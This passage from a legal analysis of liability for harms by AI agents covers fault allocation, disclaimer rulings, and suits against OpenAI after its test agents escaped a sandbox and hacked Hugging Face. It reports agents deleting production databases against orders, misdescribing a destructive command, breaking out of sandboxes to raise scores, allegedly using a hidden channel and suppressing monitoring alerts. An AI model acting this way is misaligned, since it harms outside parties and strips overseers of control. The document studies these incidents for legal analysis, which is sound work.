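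The plaintiff has the better argument on whether the design was defective, because an available safeguard is just as easy to switch on when the user is an expert. But dividing the fault favors the developer, since an expert who knowingly removes a safeguard will usually bear a large share of it, and in many states a share that large bars the claim.

### Whether the claim would get that far

A judge would probably consider the economic loss rule and the liability cap before a jury considered the sandbox advice. All three users suffered only financial loss. They could argue that the database was property separate from the agent that deleted it, but if a court disagreed, they would have only contract claims.

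The claims would also be small. Each user eventually got the data back, and contracts typically exclude liability for what they did lose, such as working time and revenue. Grigorev was offline for a day and had a higher bill. Few people would pay a lawyer to recover that, even with a strong case. The larger losses in the PocketOS incident fell partly on the rental firms, whose contracts were with PocketOS.

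### Dividing a $300,000 loss

Suppose a company loses $300,000 after its agent deletes a database, nobody can recover the data, and the economic loss rule does not apply. A jury finds the company 60 percent at fault for skipping the sandbox, the developer 25 percent at fault for leaving it off by default, and the host 15 percent at fault for deleting the backups too. The company pays the developer $200 a month, so a liability cap of 12 months' fees would be $2,400.

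Under pure comparative fault, the user recovers the 40 percent that the others caused:

40% × $300,000 = $120,000

The developer pays $75,000 of this and the host pays $45,000. The other rules leave the user with much less.

| Rule | User recovers | Developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault | $120,000 | $75,000 |
| Modified comparative fault | $0 | $0 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 |
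| Pure comparative fault, developer's cap of $2,400 applies | $47,400 | $2,400 |

The last row assumes the host has no cap. If the host's terms had the same $2,400 limit, the user would recover $4,800 in total, or 1.6 percent of the loss.

The sandbox advice affects these results by changing how the jury divides fault. Suppose the developer had hidden the advice in a manual, and the jury therefore moved 15 points of fault from the user to the developer. The user would be 45 percent at fault and the developer 40 percent, so the developer would owe $120,000 without a cap. In a pure comparative fault state, prominent advice would reduce that to $75,000, saving the developer $45,000. In a modified state, it would save the whole $120,000, because the user's share of fault would exceed the threshold for recovery. Where a $2,400 cap holds, it would save at most $2,400.

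Now suppose a customer of the user, such as a chain of car rental offices, bears the $300,000 loss. The customer was not careless and did not accept the developer's terms, so neither its own fault nor the cap reduces its claim. Under liability by share, the customer can collect $180,000 from the user, $75,000 from the developer and $45,000 from the host. If the user is bankrupt, the customer gets only $120,000.

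Under joint and several liability, the customer can collect the full $300,000 from the developer. The developer can then seek $180,000 from the user and $45,000 from the host. If the user is bankrupt, the developer may end up paying $255,000 despite bearing only a quarter of the fault. Some states instead divide the bankrupt party's share among the others in proportion to their fault, so the developer would pay $187,500 and the host $112,500.

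Under liability by share, the developer saves $3,000 for each percentage point of fault that the sandbox advice shifts to the user. Under joint liability, the developer saves nothing unless the user can pay, and a small software company that has just lost its database and its customers' trust may well be unable to.

The customer still has to overcome the economic loss rule, which is hard for a rental firm that lost only bookings. It has an easier claim against the user in contract, but the user's terms probably also cap liability.

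### Yao's "Reasonable Agent"

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a standard that would put less weight on general advice and more on what the agent did at the moment of harm. Yao draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's analysis of how people act together by fitting their plans to each other. An agent can appear to share its user's plan while following steps the user never considered. Yao wants courts to use the log of the agent's instructions and actions to find the point at which it left the task the user had authorized.

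A court would ask four questions about the harmful step:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of smaller goals or actions connect that goal to the step?
3. Was the step within the permissions that the agent had?
4. Was the step high-risk, for instance because it was irreversible or affected other people, and did the agent take it without confirmation?

If the step served the user's goal but the user had not authorized it, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor. Someone who lets a contractor choose the methods is generally not liable for them, so responsibility would tend to fall on the developer or deployer. If the step did not serve the goal, even indirectly, Yao compares the agent to an employee who has left the job to pursue their own business. The user would then bear no responsibility, and the developer would be strictly liable for a design defect.

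To meet the standard, a developer would have to build an agent that:

- describes any high-risk action and gets the user's confirmation first
- shows how uncertain its recommendations are and where they come from
- checks during long tasks that it is still pursuing the user's goal
- keeps tamper-evident logs

A user could waive some of this by choosing an autonomous mode. The waiver would increase the user's share of fault if it was informed, specific and proportionate to the risk. It would not cover every consequential act the agent might then take.

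Under the standard, Replit would clearly be responsible, because its agent took a destructive step without confirmation and against repeated orders, and Lemkin had waived nothing. Replit's chief executive also concluded that the company was responsible.

The PocketOS case is harder. The agent deleted a volume to try to fix the credential, so the step was probably an unauthorized means to an authorized goal. The deletion could not be undone through the API, and Yao's standard would have required the developer to make the agent stop and ask first. But the third question has two possible answers, because the token permitted the deletion and Crane's written rules prohibited it. Yao asks about both the agent's declared scope and its granted permissions, but does not explain which should prevail when they conflict. If a token were enough to authorize the deletion, users would bear the consequences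 of a host's badly designed permissions.

Grigorev's agent announced that it would run "terraform destroy", and he let it. A court could call that confirmation, but the agent described the command as a cleaner way to remove duplicates and did not mention the live database, so he did not knowingly agree to delete it. The confirmation requirement would have helped only if the agent had listed what it was about to delete. He also turned off permission requests in general, which is probably not the specific waiver that Yao has in mind.

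Yao admits that users may get used to confirmation requests and stop reading them. The experiment in which most paid testers approved a dangerous command suggests that this problem is real. Yao's requests would cover only high-risk actions, so they would be rarer, which should help. But the developer would still need a reliable way to recognize those actions. According to the explanation Crane obtained from the PocketOS agent, the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. Requiring confirmation for every deletion would be safer than relying on the agent's judgment of risk.

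The agent's explanation also shows why Yao is right to emphasize logs. Crane published it as a confession in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. The Daily WTF objects that a language model asked to explain itself produces plausible text from the conversation, so its answer isn't a record of why it acted. A log of commands, approvals and settings would be much better evidence. The developer usually controls that log, so Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a developer whose records are missing or incomplete.

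The comparison with contractors is less convincing. That rule determines whether the person who hired a contractor must pay others for the contractor's mistakes, so it could help PocketOS if a rental firm sued it in tort. But how much PocketOS should recover for its own loss depends on comparative fault, and Yao gives no method for turning the four answers into percentages. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) addresses that problem by mapping how each person, company and AI system contributed to the harm. It treats an agent's safety architecture as evidence of whether the people behind it took reasonable care, so a sandbox left off by default would count against the developer under this approach too.

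Yao calls the framework a proposal that nobody has yet tested against court decisions. A court could use much of it without new law, because a design claim already requires an omitted safeguard, and a missing confirmation step qualifies. But the framework only allocates fault in tort, so PocketOS might persuade a jury under Yao's standard that Cursor was mostly to blame and still collect no more than the liability cap in Cursor's terms.

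## Court rulings on disclaimers attached to AI answers

Courts have ruled more often on warnings about what AI systems write than on warnings about what agents do. These rulings help predict how a judge might treat a warning on an agent, but they concern a different kind of harm. A false answer usually does damage only if somebody believes it, so a warning that makes the reader doubt the answer can prevent the damage.

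### Walters v. OpenAI: an accusation the reader did not believe

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited a gun-rights website, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had filed against Washington State's attorney general. When Riehl pasted in parts of the complaint, ChatGPT summarized them accurately. He then gave it a link to the document. ChatGPT replied that it could not access the internet, but after he tried again it produced a summary anyway. According to this summary, the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money, but the real complaint did not mention him.

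Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. Law360's *OpenAI Must Face Defamation Suit From Ga. Radio Host* reports that in January 2024 Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss the suit, in a one-page order with little explanation. In May 2025, after the parties had gathered evidence, she ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists three grounds for the decision, two of which involved warnings.

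Judge Cason's first ground was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken ChatGPT's answer as fact. OpenAI had repeatedly warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong, and Riehl had seen the warnings. In Georgia, a statement is defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the plaintiff. AEI illustrates the rule with the preacher Jerry Falwell's libel suit over an obscene parody in *Hustler* magazine, which he lost because no reasonable reader would have taken the parody as fact.

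But Riehl had other reasons for doubt. ChatGPT had told him that it could not open the link, and later that its knowledge cutoff was September 2021, well before the lawsuit began. It had given him fictional answers before. He also had a copy of the real complaint and sat on the foundation's board. Within about 90 minutes he knew that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

The general warning was therefore only one of several reasons, and probably not the most important. ChatGPT's replies about the link and the date gave Riehl grounds to distrust this particular answer, whereas OpenAI's disclaimers established only that some answers were wrong. The comparison with parody fails for the same reason. A reader of a parody knows that the whole thing is a joke, but a ChatGPT user who has read the disclaimer still doesn't know which answers to disbelieve. Law professor Eric Goldman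 points out in his blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that if such disclaimers were enough to defeat a defamation claim, this whole type of lawsuit would be over. He considers the case so weak that it offers only limited lessons.

The second ground was that Walters could not show OpenAI was at fault. He needed evidence of at least negligence and, as a public figure, also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was aware that it probably was. He offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who called its efforts to reduce errors industry-leading. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* quotes the judge as finding that OpenAI took reasonable care through both those efforts and its "robust and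 recurrent warnings to users". Because she relied on both, the decision does not establish that a warning alone would have been reasonable care.

Walters also argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all when it knew that ChatGPT made things up. Judge Cason replied that such a rule would be strict liability, not negligence. A developer accused of releasing an unfinished agent could cite this reasoning. But in the same month, the judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* accepted that releasing an app despite known risks could help establish a duty of care.

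The third ground concerned damages rather than warnings. Walters admitted that the answer had not harmed him, and he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

Walters had not asked ChatGPT anything, and nobody had warned him about its errors, but OpenAI's warnings to Riehl still helped defeat his defamation claim. Defamation damages a person's reputation by changing what others think of them, so a warning that makes readers skeptical also protects the person they are reading about.

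The result could be different with another reader. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, expects harder cases to involve people who relied on a false answer or spread it widely. She also doubts that disclaimers will remain as effective as people come to trust AI more. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) argues that if a journalist printed the accusation, the victim would still have little chance against the AI company but a better one against the newspaper, which should have checked. That is plausible where the AI company can prove it took care as easily as OpenAI did, but a victim with an opposing expert witness might do better than Walters.

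Other American suits have produced little law on disclaimers. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes a $25 million suit by Jeffery Battle, a technologist whom Microsoft's Bing confused with a convicted terrorist of almost the same name. The court sent the dispute to private arbitration at Microsoft's request. Courts normally require arbitration only of people who have agreed to it. The terms a person accepted when using one of a company's products may therefore bind them if that company's AI system harms them.

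### Companies that invited people to rely on the answer

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said he could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days after the airline issued his ticket. That was wrong, because Air Canada did not give the discount retroactively. The answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but Moffatt did not open it. He bought his tickets and applied for the discount, which Air Canada refused.

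In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ruled for Moffatt in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The tribunal found that the airline owed its chatbot's users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, according to *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024). It awarded him C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, a claim for losses caused by reasonably relying on a careless false statement.

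Air Canada pointed to the correct policy on its website. Business Law Today reports that the tribunal responded that a customer cannot be expected to check one part of a company's website against another. The tribunal also rejected the airline's apparent argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own statements.

The published accounts mention no notice that the chatbot might be wrong, so the tribunal did not have to weigh a disclaimer. A prominent one could have helped Air Canada by giving Moffatt a reason to open the link. The airline might also have had a defense in contract, but it did not give the tribunal the relevant terms. In a message to a lawyers' mailing list, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Low (2024) asks whether those terms would have been enforceable against a consumer anyway. The decision does not bind other courts, but it is a warning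 to deployers. If the clinic's website agent promised a patient a refund, the clinic would struggle to defend itself by pointing to the correct policy on another page.

Google made a similar argument in Germany about its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. For certain searches, the summaries linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps. One summary began by confirming that a publisher was "known for dubious business practices". Google's system had confused the publishers with other companies, and none of the web pages it cited linked them to such practices.

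The publishers complained in February 2026. Google referred them to an online form and then asked for more information, according to the translated judgment published by PPC Land (2026). On May 28 the Munich regional court LG München I (2026) granted an interim injunction barring Google from repeating most of the disputed claims. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that each violation could cost Google up to €250,000.

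German courts had long treated search engines as only indirectly responsible for what appears in their results, because they merely help people find other people's pages. Vetrugno (2026), in *A German Ruling on AI Overviews*, explains that a Munich court held Google directly liable for its AI summaries. The court considered them Google's own statements because Google's system combined material from several sites into new claims and only Google controlled how the system worked. It also worried that victims would otherwise have nobody to sue, because the cited sites had never made the accusations in the summaries.

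Google argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court disagreed, because being able to disprove a statement through further research does not normally excuse the person who made it. The court said the summaries made sense on their own and nothing in them indicated that they might be unreliable. It compared them to newspaper teasers. A publisher is liable for a false teaser even if the full article corrects it, because many people read only the teaser. The court added that the summaries would be much less useful if people generally regarded them as unreliable.

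Checking the answers would also have been harder than Google suggested. The Decoder cites an analysis by the startup Oumi, which found that 91 percent of the summaries' answers were correct, but the linked pages did not support 56 percent of those correct answers. A user who followed the links would often be unable to tell whether an answer was true.

The Munich court found that nothing in the text of the summaries signaled they might be unreliable, so it did not have to decide what effect a prominent warning beside each one would have had. It ordered Google to stop, not to pay damages, and such an order does not require proof that Google was careless. Evidence of good warnings and careful engineering, which helped OpenAI in Georgia, was therefore much less relevant in Munich. The ruling is not final, and *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that Google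 said it would appeal. The law may also develop differently elsewhere in Germany. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) discusses the Munich ruling alongside a decision that a Berlin court issued days later, and describes the two as part of an emerging debate.

### How much the beta label helped Apple

Unlike those cases, an older one directly concerned a preview label. Apple introduced its voice assistant Siri in October 2011 as "the coolest feature" of the iPhone 4S, and seven of the phone's ten television commercials focused on it. They showed Siri finding restaurants, sending messages and displaying guitar chords without difficulty. Four buyers sued in a federal court in California, saying Siri often misunderstood them or gave wrong answers. One asked how to play an A chord, and Siri offered to search the web for "how do you plan a quart". The buyers said they would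 not have paid as much for the phone if they had known.

Apple replied that it had disclosed Siri's beta status. At the launch, its presenters had said the demonstration was "of beta software" and admitted that Siri was not perfect. But one of them also said, "By beta, we mean that we will add more languages over time", which defines the label by planned features rather than possible errors.

In July 2013, Judge Claudia Wilken of the Northern District of California ruled that Apple's notices that Siri was in beta were not a reason to dismiss *In re iPhone 4S Consumer Litigation*. This was the first of two orders in the case. Apple relied on an earlier case about a sweepstakes mailing, in which the sweepstakes company had printed the conditions for winning right next to its claims. Judge Wilken pointed out that Apple's commercials did not mention the beta. Apple's website sometimes displayed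 an orange label beside Siri's name, but often put the notice in much smaller type at the bottom of the page. She left open whether Apple could use the notices as a defense once the court had heard the facts.

That never happened, because the buyers lost for other reasons. Judge Wilken dismissed their first complaint because it did not explain exactly what was false about the advertising, but she let them try again. They then claimed that Apple had led them to expect Siri to work "on a consistent basis". She had asked them at a hearing whether that meant 90 percent of the time or 50 percent, and they never gave a figure. Her final order, *In re iPhone 4S Consumer Litigation* (2014), held that the claim was too vague and that phrases such as "amazing assistant" were ordinary sales talk. The order mentions the beta label only in its account of the facts.

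The Ninth Circuit (2016), a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal two to one without mentioning the label. The dissenting judge called Apple's argument that it had never promised consistency "baloney". He wrote that no advertisement for a refrigerator specifies that it will keep food cold consistently, but any reasonable buyer would assume so. The decision is not binding precedent.

Apple won, but there is no sign that the label helped. The case suggests that a "research preview" notice in the footer of an AI developer's website will not end a lawsuit early if the developer's advertisements show the agent working perfectly. A customer would still have to identify a specific promise that the agent did not meet.

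Judge Wilken rejected the buyers' claim under the implied warranty of merchantability partly because the iPhone still worked as a phone. Many agent developers lack that advantage. If a company sells an agent for tidying files and it destroys them, the product has no other function.

### What the results have in common

| Case | Who complained | What the company relied on | What readers believed | Result |
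|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters | Stranger | Repeated warnings, and ChatGPT's statements about its limits | The only reader knew the answer was false | OpenAI won |
| Moffatt | Deployer's customer | Correct policy on a linked page | The customer believed the chatbot | Air Canada paid |
| AI Overviews | Strangers | Links to sources, and general distrust of AI | The summaries gave readers no reason for doubt | Injunction against Google |
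| Siri | Buyers | "Beta" at the launch and on some web pages | Buyers said they expected it to work | Apple won for other reasons |

Warnings helped the defendant only in *Walters*, where the reader had seen them and did not believe the answer. Air Canada and Google could not show that anything had made their readers doubt the answers. Both had presented the answers as a convenient substitute for searching through other pages, which made it hard to argue that people should have searched anyway.

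Differences between the legal systems explain some of this too. The Munich publishers might have lost in Georgia, where they would have had to prove fault. Walters would have had difficulty in England, where claimants must show serious harm to their reputation. Tedone doubts that a statement could cause such harm when its only reader didn't believe it. The pattern is a reasonable inference, but there are too few rulings to call it an established rule.

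### Why this reasoning is weaker for agents

A chatbot's false answer does harm only if a person accepts it, and a warning works by prompting that person to check it first. Riehl had time to check before he published anything, but the agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds. The clinic's office manager could have lost a year of billing records even while distrusting everything the agent wrote.

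The manager's doubts would not have helped the web shop's owner either. False belief played no part in taking the shop offline, so a developer could not use the argument about meaning that helped OpenAI against Walters.

The patient's injury did depend on a false belief, because the doctor trusted the allergy list. But the doctor saw an ordinary medical record, with no notice that an AI agent had altered it. The same problem arises when an agent sends messages. Suppose the clinic's agent emails patients to say that a rival clinic overcharges. They would see an email from a clinic they trust, without the developer's disclaimer. The rival would have a much stronger claim than Walters did, at least against the clinic.

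The reasoning in *Walters* applies better when an agent proposes an action and waits for approval. The user then has a statement to evaluate, and a warning that the agent makes mistakes is a reason to evaluate it carefully. A developer could argue, for example, that Alexey Grigorev should have known not to trust his agent's description of the command that deleted his database. That argument becomes less useful as developers replace approval requests with automated checks, which Anthropic made the default in Claude Code.

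Judge Cason's ruling on negligence is more useful to agent developers because it did not depend on what Riehl believed. A developer could cite its warnings as evidence of care and argue that releasing an agent it knows sometimes fails is not in itself negligent. But Walters had no evidence of what a more careful company would have done, whereas someone suing over a deleted database could point to competitors that sandbox their agents by default.

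The Munich court's point about usefulness also applies to some warnings about agents. A developer that advertises an agent for unattended work cannot easily argue that customers should have checked everything it did, because constant checking would defeat the purpose. Advice to use a sandbox is a better defense than a notice that AI can make mistakes, because the customer can follow it and still leave the agent to work alone, at least on tasks that don't need access to live systems.

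A developer could also argue that, unlike Google, it shares control of its system with the user. The Munich court stressed that Google alone controlled the system behind the summaries, whereas an agent's user gives it instructions and decides which files and passwords it can reach. This difference would support blaming the clinic for part of the damage to the web shop, but it would not show that the developer had done enough to keep its agent out of other companies' networks.

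## Harm to strangers: the Hugging Face breach and the suits against OpenAI

The owner of the web shop never saw a warning, but the developer could blame the clinic for ignoring one. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had no separate user to blame, because it was the developer, the deployer and the user. The plaintiffs in two lawsuits are now asking a California court to hold OpenAI responsible.

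### The breach

OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability in a sandbox. The agents got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers, apparently to find data that would improve their scores. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the attack to July 9–13 and counts 17,600 actions, most of which failed. California's attorney general says it lasted about two and a half days. About 700 agents took part, according to the first complaint, which Constantin (2026) summarizes in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

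In its first statement about the breach, OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it released that month, and a more capable prototype. It later said it had not intended to release any of the models that broke into Hugging Face publicly. The attorney general described them as "experimental versions" of OpenAI's models, which may explain the difference. The agents were also running without the classifiers (automated filters) that OpenAI uses to stop dangerous hacking in its released products.

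A preview label could not have helped OpenAI here, because it had no customer to give the label to. OpenAI publishes some of its models on Hugging Face, so if any contract covered the two companies' dealings there, it was probably Hugging Face's terms for its users. OpenAI has since warned dozens of other organizations that its agents entered their systems, and some of them may be its customers. OpenAI could try to send those customers' claims to arbitration, as Microsoft did with Jeffery Battle's. But a ChatGPT subscription has little to do with a break-in at the subscriber's network, so a court might well refuse.

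### The nonprofit's suit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit in New York, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime statute, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer system without permission. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) gives the fullest account.

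That statute lets a computer's owner sue for damages, including the cost of checking what an intruder changed. LASST does not own Hugging Face's computers, so it sued under another state statute, the Unfair Competition Law. That law lets a private plaintiff who has lost money or property ask a court to stop an unlawful or unfair business practice. It does not provide damages, which helps explain why LASST seeks none.

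Hugging Face has the more obvious claim, but LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that the company was not taking action, for "structural reasons" that he did not explain. Companies in the same industry often depend on each other's goodwill, so a stranger with a strong claim may have commercial reasons not to bring it. If so, developers could face far fewer claims from strangers than the law allows.

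LASST wants an order forbidding OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer system without authorization, whether directly or through agents. The statute already forbids this. An order would add the threat of contempt of court, but because of the word "knowingly", it might not cover an accident that OpenAI discovered only later. LASST also asks for a broader ban on unfair practices that threaten serious public harm. That ban would come closer to regulating how OpenAI runs its tests, but a judge may find it too vague to enforce.

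LASST also attacks a letter that resembles a usage warning addressed to everyone. In it, OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organizations to make cyber defense an immediate priority. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST cites the letter in arguing that OpenAI unfairly makes outsiders bear the consequences of its own unsafe decisions. Even if the letter is good advice, it could do little for OpenAI in court, because telling strangers to protect themselves does not give a company permission to endanger them.

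OpenAI called the breach a serious incident and the suit "completely without merit".

### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in the same court on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

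His first claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or property of a community. The usual examples are smoke and blocked roads, but California courts have applied it more widely. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in older homes because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. Bonta's theory is more traditional in one respect, because OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack during the company's tests, while the paint companies objected that they had only sold a lawful product.

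Nuisance law is mainly a way to end a continuing danger, so OpenAI could reply that the danger ended when it stopped the tests and strengthened its safeguards. That possible reply makes Bonta's list of other incidents important. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the list includes a repository of programming code, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. In some cases the agents reached the names, birth dates and addresses of employees, who are strangers even further removed from OpenAI than Hugging Face is.

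In the second claim, under the Unfair Competition Law, Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly promised the public robust monitoring and secure sandboxes while failing to follow its own policies. OpenAI's statements about safety are the basis of this claim rather than a defense to it. The state has to show only that they were likely to deceive the public, not that Hugging Face read or relied on them.

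Bonta wants court-ordered changes, any profits from the practices he calls risky, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. The size of the penalties depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control once each, the total would be:

80 × $2,500 = $200,000

That is trivial for OpenAI. But courts may instead count each misleading statement, or each person who received one, as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, counting each of its misleading communications about pelvic mesh separately.

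OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta disputes the last claim, saying OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents.

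| | LASST | California |
|---|---|---|
| Main claims | Unauthorized computer access, unfair business practices | Public nuisance, misleading statements about safety |
| Must show a loss of its own | Yes | No |
| Must show that OpenAI acted knowingly | Yes, for the computer-access claim | Not for the misleading statements |
| Wants | Injunction and legal fees | Injunction, abatement, profits and penalties |

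Other states are also pressing OpenAI. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to the company in August about preserving evidence of the breach. The coalition believes OpenAI may have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Florida, which had sued OpenAI in June, asked a court on September 28 to stop the company from developing models without independent oversight. By early December, news outlets had reported no ruling on the merits of LASST's or California's suit.

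### Which defenses remain without a contract

OpenAI has to defend its own conduct because it has no disclaimer, liability cap or careless customer to rely on. It can still dispute whether it could foresee the harm, whether it acted knowingly, whether it caused the plaintiff's loss and, in LASST's case, whether the plaintiff may sue.

OpenAI's weakest defense is probably that it couldn't have foreseen the breach. OpenAI called the breach "unprecedented", while Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable". But negligence usually requires only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills with some safeguards off, and the danger to outside systems was an obvious reason for having a sandbox. Bonta also points out that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which is evidence that it understood the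 danger.

OpenAI has a better argument that it took reasonable care. It used a sandbox, and it says its agents found a previously unknown vulnerability. A careful company can miss a flaw that nobody has discovered. The argument is weaker for what followed the first escape if OpenAI had already received signs that the isolation was failing. Replying that every major lab faces the same problem won't help OpenAI much either, since Judge Hand held the tugboat owners liable for failing to take a precaution that most of their trade also neglected.

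Whether OpenAI knew what its agents were doing is a closer question. LASST alleges that the agents had reached the internet by May 26 and had taken control of an internal tool a month later. It says OpenAI took the tool offline on July 5 and resumed the tests on July 7, days before the attack on Hugging Face. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the central allegation is that OpenAI failed to rein in agents it knew were running amok. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only after Hugging Face did. Forlini cites a Reuters report that employees began to see signs of the escape in OpenAI's systems on the weekend of July 18.

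LASST therefore argues, as a fallback, that OpenAI's staff were willfully blind. In American law this generally means a person believed a fact was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. LASST's best evidence is the decision to restart the tests. But an engineer could know that agents had misused an internal tool without believing that the agents were about to enter another company's servers. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs, and missing them would be carelessness rather than knowledge.

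LASST also alleges that the agents themselves acted knowingly. It cites a report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, which found that some agents described their conduct in their written reasoning as "out of scope and unethical". If human employees had written this, a court could often attribute their knowledge to their employer, but it is unclear whether a court would treat an agent's reasoning the same way. A California statute in force since January, Civil Code section 1714.46, stops OpenAI from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously, but LASST still has to prove that somebody acted knowingly.

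The web shop's owner would have even more trouble with this requirement. The clinic's manager only wanted some files tidied, and the developer may never have heard of the shop. Unless the manager's or developer's logs showed otherwise, the owner would have to sue for negligence and face the economic loss rule, which a claim under the computer-crime statute would have helped the owner avoid.

OpenAI can hardly deny that its agents caused the breach at Hugging Face. It could point to weaknesses in other companies' systems, but an intruder does not usually escape liability because the victim's security was weak. If Hugging Face sued for negligence, a jury could still reduce its damages if its own security was careless. This would be the closest equivalent to blaming a user for running an agent without a sandbox, although Hugging Face never chose to run the agents.

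LASST will have a harder time proving that the breach caused its own loss. It says that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators, civil society and the public, and that they have given three briefings. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that diverting staff time can give an organization standing, the right to bring a claim, if the work responds to a threat to its existing mission and isn't preparation for the lawsuit. The medical association had spent at least 200 hours on its response. OpenAI will probably argue that briefing people about an AI incident is normal work for a legal advocacy group, or preparation for a lawsuit.

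LASST's standing may be the weakest part of its case. A court could dismiss the suit for lack of standing without deciding whether OpenAI's tests were safe or who is responsible for what an agent does. Bonta does not face this problem, because the attorney general can sue on the public's behalf without having suffered a loss himself. The state's case is therefore more likely to produce a ruling on OpenAI's conduct, unless the two sides settle.

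### Sandbox advice after developers' own sandboxes failed

A developer that tells customers to use a sandbox implies that a sandbox works. OpenAI's sandbox failed, and Anthropic has had failures too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described the exercises as simulations, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

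Anthropic judged the models' behavior misaligned, meaning contrary to what it wants from them, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment, whereas LASST alleges that the OpenAI agents communicated through a hidden channel.

The two companies' sandboxes also failed in different ways. Anthropic's models reached the internet without having to defeat any barrier, because their sandbox was connected to it by mistake. That supports the view that isolation works if people set it up properly. This sandbox did not follow the usual advice, and checking the network settings before each test would have been an easy precaution.

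But the same facts weaken the advice as a defense. If specialists at a leading AI company can misconfigure a test environment, a developer should expect a clinic's office manager to do so too. Anthropic's incidents therefore support building sandboxes into the product more than they discredit sandboxes in general.

OpenAI's case is more troubling because its agents were isolated and got out anyway. Even a careful clinic couldn't reliably stop an agent that can find flaws the sandbox's makers don't know about. Still, OpenAI had given these agents hacking tasks and removed some of their safeguards. An agent that tidies files for a clinic normally has its safeguards on and no reason to attack anything. The breach shows that a sandbox can fail under unusually severe conditions, but not how often sandboxes fail in ordinary use.

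An imperfect sandbox can still be worth having. In the earlier example, the expected loss without one was $50 per installation. If a default sandbox stopped only 80 percent of accidents, it would save $40, so a $5 setting would still be an obvious precaution under Judge Hand's test. Because $10 of expected loss would remain, a developer whose agents can get out of a sandbox might also need to limit the agents' access to passwords, watch for unusual network traffic, and be able to stop the agents quickly.

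Telling customers to monitor their own agents would be a poor substitute. OpenAI says it learned of the July attack from the victim, and Boone reports that the company disclosed in October that agents it used internally had suppressed monitoring alerts. A small clinic is unlikely to supervise its agent better than the company that built it.

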